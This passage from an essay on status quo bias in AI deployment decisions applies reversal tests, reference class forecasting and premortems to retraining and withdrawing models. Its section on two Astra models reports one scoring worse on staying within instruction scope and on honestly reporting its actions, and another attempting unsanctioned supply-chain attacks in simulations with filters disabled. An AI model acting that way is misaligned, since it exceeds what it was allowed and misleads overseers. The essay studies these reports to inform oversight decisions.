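A board may also accept that a better value exists but think the search for it is too risky. Suppose retraining has a 90% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 10% chance of losing 12. The expected result is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the board should leave the model alone, although retraining would probably help. If the possible loss were only 5 units, the expected result would be +0.4 and the board should go ahead. Uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse, because results can also turn out better than expected. Bostrom and Ord suspected that people imagine the bad surprises more vividly than the good ones. Being able to roll back a failed update quickly also limits the possible loss.

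The last answer appeals to a "person-affecting" view of ethics, which holds that people should benefit those who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone decides, but have no general duty to create others with better lives. A drastic enhancement might turn one person into somebody else, which could be bad for the original person. Bostrom and Ord replied that children change enormously as they grow up, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them.

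Someone who believes that a model has interests could object to heavy retraining because the retrained model might be a different individual. This objection passes the reversal test, since it applies equally to changes in both directions. But it also applies to earlier updates of the same size, so a board that approved those without mentioning it should explain why it matters now. An objection based on a promise to particular users can also pass the test. If a developer has guaranteed a hospital stable behaviour until June, a change in either direction breaks the guarantee.

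Bostrom and Ord applied the test only to judgments about consequences and left open whether some moral rule might forbid a change that would have good results. A director who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it could therefore pass the reversal test and still have a k above 1.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with transition costs and duties to individuals. In it, a poison has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will end up more intelligent than before the poison arrived.

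Poisoning the water again to prevent this rise in intelligence would be absurd. But anyone who lets it happen is accepting an increase that many people reject when someone proposes it directly. The story separates two meanings of "status quo": the present level of a quantity, and whatever happens if nobody acts. People must act to keep intelligence at its present level, first to stop it from falling and later to stop it from rising.

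For the chatbot, a board that has rejected both 15% and 25% would answer two questions:

1. "A popular app is about to add instructions that will make our model accept 25% of mistaken claims. Would we retrain the model to bring the share back to 20%?"
2. "Two years later, the app drops those instructions, and the share is about to fall to 15%. Would we retrain the model again to bring it back up to 20%?"

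Under the test, answering yes and then no creates a strong presumption in favour of retraining the model to 15% now. Bostrom and Ord argued that the second answer already accounts for transition costs, risk and duties to individuals. This seems right for the burdens of living with the new behaviour, such as users having to get used to it. But the second answer doesn't account for the cost of the retraining itself, which Bostrom and Ord could ignore because they assumed a cheap therapy.

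Suppose retraining costs 1 unit and the board counts harm over only one year. Going from 25% to 20% saves 1.33 units, so the answer to the first question is yes. Going from 15% to 20% would cost 1 unit and do more harm, so the answer to the second is no. Yet retraining from 20% to 15% saves only 0.67 units, less than it costs. An unbiased board would therefore answer yes and then no, and still be right to leave the model alone. The philosopher Christian Weidemann raised a related objection in 2009, that the double test can obscure the practical question of how transition costs compare with benefits.

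Omission bias can also distort the second answer, because restoring the old behaviour requires action. Both problems shrink if staff instead ask, "If both were free and took the same effort, would we choose 15% or 20%?" A board that chooses 15% can then decide separately whether the improvement is worth the cost of retraining.

### Would we release this model today?

Withdrawal has no obvious opposite, because a model is either in service or not. The double reversal can still be adapted by imagining that the model went offline by accident:

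1. "A data centre is about to close, which will take the model offline. Would we pay to move it to other servers?"
2. "Suppose we did not, and customers have since moved to other models. The data centre has reopened. Would we put the model back in service?"

If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the board mainly wants to avoid the disruption of moving customers and doesn't much value the model itself. It can then weigh that disruption against the harm of keeping the model.

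A shorter question serves much the same purpose: "Knowing what we know now, would we release this model today?" The answer should account for faults discovered since the launch and any better model now available.

A board may be right to keep a model that it would not release today. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 1.5 units, so a board should release it only if the expected harm is below 1.5. Once customers depend on the model, withdrawing it also causes 1.7 units of disruption, so an unbiased board should withdraw it only if the expected harm is above 3.2. If the expected harm is 2, the board would be right not to release the model today and also right not to withdraw it immediately.

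The question is still useful here because it shows that the model does 0.5 units more harm than good and that only the disruption justifies keeping it. The board should help customers move, and withdraw the model once the remaining disruption falls below 0.5 units. In the meantime, it could close the model to new customers, who have nothing to migrate.

Omission bias can also lead a board to answer no, because releasing a model is an act. A board with k = 2 would give the harm double weight, so it would refuse to release this model if the expected harm were above 0.75. A yes is therefore stronger evidence for keeping a model than a no is for withdrawing it, as long as the people answering don't depend on its revenue.

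### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced decisions about a deployed model and an unreleased one. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the newer model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

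GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of its instructions and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

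On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published adverse results for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had asked the model to complete simulated cybersecurity tests and watched whether it attacked targets outside them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The attacks touched no real systems, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

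GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra had both gone beyond their instructions in tests, yet OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra in service and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not in use. Status quo bias would produce this pattern, so the question is worth reversing: "If GPT-6.1 Astra were in service and GPT-6 Astra were finished but unreleased, would we switch to GPT-6 Astra?"

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra to be worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety measures, so it could consistently say that it would switch to GPT-6 Astra if GPT-6.1 Astra were already in service. It had made a similar switch in April 2025, when it returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. On this evidence, its preference for GPT-6 Astra need not depend on which model was already in service.

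Asking whether to release GPT-6 Astra is a separate test of the decision to keep it, and OpenAI had in effect answered that question 25 days earlier. AISI tested the model before its release, and OpenAI's launch safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), had a section on the institute's alignment evaluation. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket, reported that independent tests had found violations of scope. OpenAI therefore knew at least some of the bad news when it released the model. The default then was to leave the model unreleased, so status quo bias would have favoured holding it back. Commercial pressure could explain the release, but so could a sound judgment that the safeguards were good enough.

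Those safeguards are another reason not to infer bias from the contrast. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block unauthorised activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them. OpenAI (2026) had warned in August that some outside tests lower safeguards to measure underlying capability and do not show how models normally behave in public use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes a similar caution about later results.

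Filters reduce the harm a model does, but its tendencies still matter. If filters stop 95 of every 100 attempted attacks, a model that attempts 20 completes one and a model that attempts 40 completes two, so the second is still twice as dangerous.

The two Astra models also did not go through the same test in the published results. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, while AISI compared GPT-6 Astra with older models. The choice of test can change the ranking, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's own tests had found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. To make a case for bias, an outsider would need to test both Astra models in the same way, with the same safeguards, and find that GPT-6 Astra did no better. The outsider would also need to show that withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would cause too little disruption to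 justify keeping it.

A company's release standard can protect its current model. If the standard is "no worse than the current model", any fault in that model becomes acceptable, and the company may reject one successor after another without reconsidering the model its customers are using. A company can apply a fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a standard test, to both the current model and its successors. In this case the wait was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

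Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with OpenAI's decision but argued that a private company should not make it. A regulator that shared this concern could require a developer to answer the release question in writing whenever serious adverse results appear for a deployed model. It could also require the developer to run the same tests on that model and any planned replacement.

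### Objections to the reversal tests

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argued that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought. He also argued that they had not made the burden of proof clear enough and had overlooked a way of meeting it.

The test can be applied to a model's agreeableness, which a developer can slightly increase or decrease, but not to closing a security hole, which has no useful opposite. The burden of proof is also hard to set, because an engineer with long experience of a model may rightly sense that its present settings work well without being able to explain why. Bostrom and Ord claimed only that a failure to explain a preference gives reason to suspect bias. If the engineer can't explain the preference, the developer could try the retrained version on 1% of users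 and compare the results.

In *If and Then*, a 2007 article criticising speculative ethics, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to treating human beings as sets of separate parameters to optimise one at a time, without regard to their history. A similar objection applies to retraining AI models, because making a model less agreeable may also make it less patient or less willing to help.

This objection doesn't defeat the argument about peaks. If a model has many traits, its present combination is even less likely to be the best available, because it would have to be better than every nearby combination. But the developer may not know which changes would improve the model, or may be unable to change one trait without affecting others. Staff can allow for this by testing a retrained version and asking the board about that version as a whole, including its side effects.

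The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, partly because people may reasonably care more about an existing thing of value than about an equally good replacement. For instance, a family might refuse to swap its old house for a slightly better one, and few people would call that a mistake. Users who miss a retired model's character may be attached to it in a similar way.

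If Nebel is right, a model can have value because it already exists, and preferring it for that reason is not necessarily a bias. But the argument applies only to what is valuable. It could justify keeping a model's sense of humour when retraining it, but not its habit of giving dangerous advice. A board can also calculate how much people's attachment to a model would have to be worth to justify keeping it. If the expected harm from keeping the model exceeds all the other losses from withdrawal by 2 units, the attachment would have to be worth more than 2. The board should also consider that the people who love a model may not be the people it harms.

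### Evidence that reversing the question changes answers

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and philosophers have often taken this as evidence that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It Is Real?* (2010). He told participants to imagine that they were already in the machine by mistake and asked whether they wanted to leave.

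When participants learned only that they could return to their real lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine. Half stayed when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87% stayed when told they were really in prison. If people cared only about reality, nearly all should have left, so some of the reluctance to plug in may be a preference for the life they already have. The experiment is weaker evidence about boards, because participants were making an imaginary choice about their own lives, and some may have stayed for the sake of people they knew in the machine.

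A survey of Californian electricity customers asked about a more ordinary decision. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of the customers with the more reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable one. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% wanted the better service at its higher price.

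The two groups had opposite starting points, so each group's choices show roughly what the other might have chosen if the question had been reversed. The groups may also have had good reasons to choose differently. For example, a household with a reliable supply might have bought more equipment that depends on it.

Other experiments have changed the order in which people think about their reasons. *Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) studied why people who own a mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as others would forgo to get one. Owners tended to think first about reasons to keep the mug, which made the opposing reasons harder to bring to mind. Having people consider the reasons in the opposite order could eliminate the gap. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that changing the order of people's thoughts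 could also weaken the influence of a default.

A board could list the reasons to retrain or withdraw a model before the reasons to keep it. The order probably matters most before anyone has taken a position. Lee and colleagues got a first answer from language models, then prompted them to suppose the default was reversed. The models' omission bias rose, perhaps because they were justifying their first answer. People may do the same, so the board should ask the reversed question at the start of the meeting.

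Judgments depend on wording as well as order. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% of participants favoured a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people from a disease. When others read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% favoured it.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on this kind of wording, with 49,564 participants. When different people read each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. If one person were picked at random from each group, their judgments would differ in the expected direction about 64% of the time at 0.50 and 56% at 0.22, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

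So wording has an effect, though probably a small one. The analysis covered moral judgments and left out studies that measured only choices or behaviour. It also compared positive with negative descriptions, which is different from reversing a default. Some researchers dispute whether the two descriptions always convey the same information. Even so, a board paper that reports only that "98% of users receive safe advice" may produce a different judgment from one that reports only that "2% receive dangerous advice", and it is easy to report both figures.

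### What new decision-makers do

Someone who takes over a decision from another person faces a real version of the release question, because they inherit a product they did not choose. Andrew Grove used this idea in 1985, when he was president of Intel and the company was losing money on memory chips. In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), he recalled asking Intel's chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that the newcomer would get Intel out of memory chips, and he and Grove eventually did so themselves.

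Intel later prospered as a processor maker, which is partly why the story is famous. Companies that asked the same question and abandoned a good product are less likely to have written about it.

Two studies of real changes in management offer broader evidence. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. Changes among a bank's senior managers predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs of bad loans. *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (Michael Weisbach, 1995) looked at companies that had recently bought other businesses. These companies became more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable, around the time of a change in management.

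These results fit the idea that people are slow to abandon their own choices, but other explanations are possible. A new manager who records losses early can blame the previous manager and show better results later, even if both agree on what the loans or businesses are worth. A board may also hire a new chief executive to sell a failing division. Or poor performance may cause both the change of manager and the sale.

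Weisbach found the same pattern whether the previous chief executive had resigned or retired on schedule. A scheduled retirement seldom depends on how one acquisition performs, so poor performance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A wish to blame the predecessor could still explain it. Neither study shows that the newcomers made better decisions, since they may have written off loans that borrowers would have repaid or sold businesses that would have recovered.

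The old managers may also have been reluctant more because they were defending their own past decisions than because they preferred the status quo. This distinction matters when a company chooses who should review a model. A director who joined after the launch has no earlier vote to defend but can still be attached to a familiar product. That director could answer the release question in writing before the product team presents its case. Newcomers may know less about why customers depend on the model, however, so they should read a written list of the downsides of withdrawal before answering.

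## Estimating outcomes from comparable past cases

Besides listing the downsides of withdrawing a model and of keeping it, the board has to estimate how likely the model is to cause harm and how likely a replacement is to go wrong. People usually make these estimates from the details of the case. Engineers who plan to retrain a model, for example, think about the fault, the fix and the tests they will run. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, called this the inside view. It tends to be optimistic, because a plan describes success and leaves out most of the ways to fail.

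The outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. An engineer using it asks how many earlier updates caused new faults before considering what is special about the current one.

### Reference class forecasting

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, trace the idea to work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned it into a procedure for planners:

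1. Choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar to the present one.
2. Collect the outcome of every case in the class, including the failures.
3. Work out the distribution, meaning what share of cases turned out how well or badly.
4. Place the present case in that distribution, adjusting if it is clearly more or less risky than the others.

Planners first used the procedure in 2004, to estimate the cost of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, according to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

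Optimism can return at the fourth step, because most teams believe that their own project is safer than average. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) suggests that an unbiased inside estimate should either match the outside view or come with clear and reliable evidence for the difference. A team might meet this standard by showing that it can now undo an update within an hour, which was impossible in the earlier cases. Saying that its engineers are careful would not be enough, since the engineers behind earlier failures were probably careful too.

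### Combining the class with the team's own estimate

A team often knows something useful about its own case, so a forecaster may not want to discard its estimate. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe a version of the procedure that moves the team's estimate towards the class average. The less reliable such estimates have been, the further it moves:

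corrected estimate = class average + r × (team's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between the team's past estimates and the actual outcomes. The forecaster uses the class average if r is 0, because the team's estimates have had no predictive value, and uses the team's estimate unchanged if r is 1.

Suppose engineers think that retraining a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious new fault, but 4 of the company's last 50 updates (8%) caused one. With r = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (2 − 8) = 5%. In the earlier table, a 2% chance of a fault of size 50 contributed 1 unit to the total of 3 for retraining. At 5% it contributes 2.5, which raises the total to 4.5. This exceeds the expected harm of keeping the model, which was 4, so an unbiased board should now keep the model unchanged.

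The formula leaves some optimism uncorrected if the team's estimates are always too low. Suppose the engineers' past estimates averaged 3% when the true rate was 8%. An estimate of 2% is only one point below their average, so a better correction is 8 + 0.5 × (2 − 3) = 7.5%. Both calculations assume that estimates and outcomes vary by about the same amount.

The board should also use comparable past cases to correct its estimate of the harm from keeping the model. If it uses them only for retraining and accepts the product team's assurance that the known fault is rare, it will favour keeping the model as it is, even with k = 1.

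### Choosing an allowance

An average can obscure the cases that matter most. The UK Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) gives average cost overruns for several kinds of project, measured from the estimate at final approval, but these averages leave out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Half overran by no more than | 80% overran by no more than |
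|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Road | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% |

The typical IT project came in on budget, but a minority went so far over that the average overrun was 42%.

A planner can use the percentiles to choose an allowance. For a railway with a basic estimate of £100 million, a budget of £119 million has a 50% chance of being enough, and a budget of £160 million has an 80% chance. As a rule of thumb, the report suggests the 50th percentile for a low allowance, the 65th for a middle one and the 80th for a high one.

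A developer could set notice periods in the same way. If half of customers needed up to three months to move off earlier models and 80% needed up to six, three months' notice would leave half of them unready and six months' notice a fifth. The right percentile depends on how much harm an unready customer would suffer.

### How long Claude models last

Anthropic's public list of models has enough dates for a small forecast. Anthropic retired eleven Claude snapshots (fixed versions with a date in their names) between July 2025 and November 2026. The table counts from the date in the name, which can be slightly earlier than the release.

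| Snapshot | Date in name | Retired | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 365 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet 3.5, second version | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 371 | 12.2 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 397 | 13.0 |
| Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 397 | 13.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 14.0 |
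| Haiku 3.5 | 22 Oct 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 485 | 15.9 |
| Sonnet 3.5, first version | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 495 | 16.3 |
| Sonnet 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 21 Jul 2025 | 508 | 16.7 |
| Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 676 | 22.2 |
| Haiku 3 | 7 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 774 | 25.4 |

The median is 427 days, or 14 months, and nine of the eleven had retired within 17 months.

Counting only retired models makes lifetimes look shorter than they are, because it leaves out models that are still running. There were two such models in early December 2026. Opus 4.5 is due to retire on 22 January 2027, after 447 days. Haiku 4.5 was 430 days old on 5 December and had no retirement date, so with 60 days' notice it will last at least 490 days. Including both raises the median to 447 days, or 14.7 months.

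A developer whose models have similar lifetimes can use these figures to choose a term for a sunset date. An 18-month term would have expired for only two of the eleven models, because the other nine had been retired by then. A 12-month term would have expired for all eleven, but the median model had only two months left at that point, so letting it lapse would have prevented at most two months of harm. At six months, the median model still had eight months left. A first term of about six months therefore brings the decision to the board while it can still make a real difference.

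The list cannot show how likely a model is to need withdrawing for cause. All eleven retirements were scheduled, but eleven cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each model had a 20% chance of being withdrawn for cause, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no such withdrawals among eleven models. The list also omits temporary withdrawals, such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

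### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical device recalls offer a larger set of comparable cases. In the United States, a recall means that a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the law (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). A software correction can count as a recall, so the nearest equivalent for AI models is retraining and withdrawal combined, and the rate of withdrawal alone would be lower.

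Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once. That share understates the risk over a device's life, because many of the devices were new. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that 3.4% of devices would be recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

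The risk of a first recall fell with age. Among devices not recalled in their first year, about 1.6% a year were first recalled over the next two years, and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. If AI models follow the same pattern, a developer should hold the first review early and could space later ones further apart. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggested a kind of sunset date, where clearance lapses unless the company supplies confirmatory data.

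The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Suppose a company sells AI software that reads chest scans on ordinary computers, and has never tested it in a clinical study. For illustration, treat the recall rate as the chance that keeping the product causes a harm of 100 units, and assume replacing it costs 3 units. An unbiased board should then replace the product if the recall rate is above 3%.

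| Reference class | Recalled | Rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products that are software only | 14 of 664 | 2.1% | Keep |
| All AI devices | 43 of 903 | 4.8% | Replace |
| AI devices without a clinical study | 17 of 218 | 7.8% | Replace |
| Devices of all kinds, except for plastic surgery | 5,158 of 45,182 | 11.4% | Replace |

The first three rates come from *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The last comes from *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* and covers devices that reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route between 2008 and 2023. That route requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The scan reader belongs to all four classes.

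The broadest class, 510(k) devices in general, is a poor match because its products fail in different ways from AI devices. Chen and colleagues found that software design caused 42% of recalls of AI devices but only 7% of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. The software-only class looks like a better match, since Ren and colleagues found that AI devices combining software with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall risk of software alone, after adjusting for other differences.

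The effect of the missing clinical study is harder to judge. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren and colleagues also saw more recalls among devices without a study, but the link was weaker and uncertain in their statistical model. A forecaster might start at 2.1% and move up somewhat for the missing study, which brings the estimate close to the 3% threshold. With only 14 recalls in the class, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.5%. The board cannot settle this decision with recall data and should rely more on tests of the product itself.

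A high recall rate doesn't show that the approval process was lax. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices approved by the FDA's stricter route had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices. The stricter route handles the more dangerous devices, which probably explains much of the difference. Likewise, if a developer tests most carefully the models it expects to have problems, it could find more withdrawals among those models than among the rest.

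### Counting failed updates

The most relevant figure for a decision to retrain a chatbot is how often earlier updates to similar models made something worse. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 is a well-known failure, but calculating a failure rate also requires counting the updates that went well. Few journalists report uneventful updates, so a developer's own release log is a better source than news stories, which overrepresent failures.

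The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. Rollbacks are easy to count, but staff may leave a bad update in place because customers have already adapted to it. If a company rolled back 4 of 50 updates and later found that another 3 had made the model worse for some users, its rollback rate is 8% and its rate of harmful updates is 14%. The 14% figure belongs in an estimate of the risk of retraining. Medical recall counts have a similar gap because Lee, Kramer and colleagues could not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

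A short log also leaves a wide margin of error. Four failures in 50 updates are consistent with a true failure rate from about 3% to 19%. Developers could narrow the range by pooling their records, although each would have to admit its failures to competitors. Cantarelli and colleagues note that private companies may be reluctant to disclose project data for the same reason.

### Choosing the class

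The main weakness of the method is the choice of reference class. A broad class contains many cases that differ in important ways, while a narrow one may contain too few to be reliable. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar and studied 52 projects. Cantarelli and colleagues report that forecasts in that study became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more properties, but less reliable as the classes shrank.

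The Department for Transport's report treats a class of fewer than 20 projects as too small, and by that standard the eleven Claude snapshots are not enough. It recommends using worldwide data when a British class has fewer than 20 projects. Worldwide, 80% of bridge and tunnel projects overran by no more than 62%. The equivalent British figure was 107%, but it was based on only six projects.

Adding cases can also change the estimate. In 2008 Flyvbjerg calculated that a rail project needed an allowance of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget. The 2020 figure was 19%, a difference of £210 million on a £1 billion line. Britain's original 2004 guidance drew on 46 rail projects, and the update drew on 355.

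For AI developers, old cases also go out of date. Retired Claude snapshots dated 2024 lasted a median of 16.5 months, and those dated 2025 lasted 13. The 2025 median remains 13 when the two snapshots still in service are included. A forecaster who uses all the cases will probably overestimate how long the next model will last, but there are very few recent cases to use instead. Failure rates may change just as fast, because each generation of models has new abilities and safeguards.

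A truly new product may have no close precedent. Researchers who estimated the cost of nuclear fusion power plants, none of which existed, argued for comparing them with other projects that were similarly new and complex. A developer of an unusually autonomous model could likewise look at how often other new kinds of automation had to be withdrawn. That would be a very rough guide, but it could at least show that a forecast of no problems was out of line with experience.

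One partial solution is to use a broad class but give more weight to the most similar cases. Lovallo and two colleagues found in a 2012 experiment that this approach produced better forecasts than regression models did. But whoever judges which cases are similar may have a stake in the answer.

Anyone who wants a particular result can look for a class that produces it. In the scan-reader example, a product team could choose software-only products and report a risk of 2.1%, while a rival team that wanted the product replaced could choose all devices and report 11.4%, without either team inventing a number. A board can make this harder by having someone without a stake choose the class in writing before anyone collects the outcomes. It can also ask for results from several reasonable classes. If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, replacing the product would be the better choice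 under all four classes in the table, so there would be no need to argue about which class was best.

### Results in public works

In 2003 Britain became the first country to require reference class forecasting for large public projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with an earlier government study of 50 large public projects. The average cost overrun was 38% before the change and 5% after it.

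Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had not used the method. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did so. American planners aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

These are the most encouraging field results for the method, but the comparison has several gaps. The earlier British group was not limited to transport. Park's study included only completed projects, which leaves out those that failed badly enough to be cancelled. It also measured only cost increases after full design, although much of the increase happens earlier.

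A smaller overrun also doesn't mean a cheaper project. If a road will cost £130 million, it overruns a £100 million budget by 30% and a £125 million budget by 4%, but taxpayers pay £130 million either way. They may even pay more with the larger budget, because managers tend to spend an allowance once they have it.

Individual forecasts remained imprecise. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over and varied more than the American ones. The reference class corrected the average error but did not show which projects would go wrong. Similarly, a developer might learn from a good reference class that one update in twelve fails, but would still need tests to identify the bad one.

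In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the forecasts for 25 roadworks projects with those for 863 similar projects. Cantarelli and colleagues count the results as support for estimating from comparable past cases. The results showed how accurate past forecasts had been, which a planner needs to know to set an allowance, but they did not show whether later budgets improved.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation simulates a project thousands of times using estimated ranges for each part, and earned value management projects the final cost from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

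According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Batselier and Vanhoucke's 2016 test used a single construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes of past projects, from construction in general to office finishing, and their method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. It also performed better in their later study of 23 projects.

In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, estimating from comparable past cases gave the best forecasts before the design was complete, but statistical methods based on detailed estimates did better afterwards. A developer might rely on past updates when deciding whether to begin retraining, then give more weight to test results once the retrained version exists. A researcher who examined 110 transport projects in Iceland saw no urgent need for the method because existing forecasts were working well.

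The clearest negative case is a Danish public project worth 23.6 billion kroner, which failed to meet its objectives although its planners had used reference class forecasting. Themsen (2019), who followed the project in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, argued that a network of people and tools produces an estimate, and that people's biased efforts to establish the figure continue after a debiasing technique is introduced. The case shows that adopting the method doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. It can't show that the method is inaccurate in general, since even a project with an accurately forecast 80% chance of success fails one time in five.

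Planners can also offset an expected correction in advance. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies on the risk that a project's sponsors will submit a lower initial estimate because they know officials will later raise it. An AI product team that expects a safety reviewer to double its risk estimate could halve the estimate first. The reviewer can limit this by comparing the team's past estimates with actual results and publishing the comparison.

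### Better forecasts and better decisions

Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015 and worked out which ones the Bank would have rejected if it had used reference class forecasting. The Bank would have avoided some dams that lost money, but it would also have rejected some that turned out to be worthwhile, and the lost benefits were larger than the avoided losses.

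Errors in the dams' estimated value came mainly from errors in estimating their benefits and were only weakly related to errors in estimating their costs. Raising the cost estimates therefore corrected the less important error and made both good and bad dams look worse.

A board deciding whether to retrain a faulty model could make the wrong choice if it uses past cases to correct only the forecast cost. Suppose staff expect retraining to prevent 6 units of harm at a cost of 4, and past cases show that such costs are usually 75% higher than forecast. The corrected cost is 7, which exceeds the expected benefit, so the board leaves the model alone. But if past retraining also prevented 50% more harm than forecast, the corrected estimates are a benefit of 9 and a cost of 7, and the board should retrain. It therefore needs data from past cases on both the costs and the benefits of retraining.

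Even an accurate forecast does not remove omission bias. The outside view corrects the estimates of p and the size of each loss, but a board with k = 2 would still double the loss from acting when it compares the options.

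## Running a premortem on keeping as well as on changing

Past cases can give a board a failure rate, but they seldom show how this particular decision might go wrong. The people who work on the model may already have doubts that they would share if encouraged to speak. In a premortem, a team assumes that a decision has already failed and writes down why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes this as the opposite of a postmortem, because the team identifies possible causes of failure while it can still prevent them.

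### Klein's procedure

The exercise begins once the team has heard the plan:

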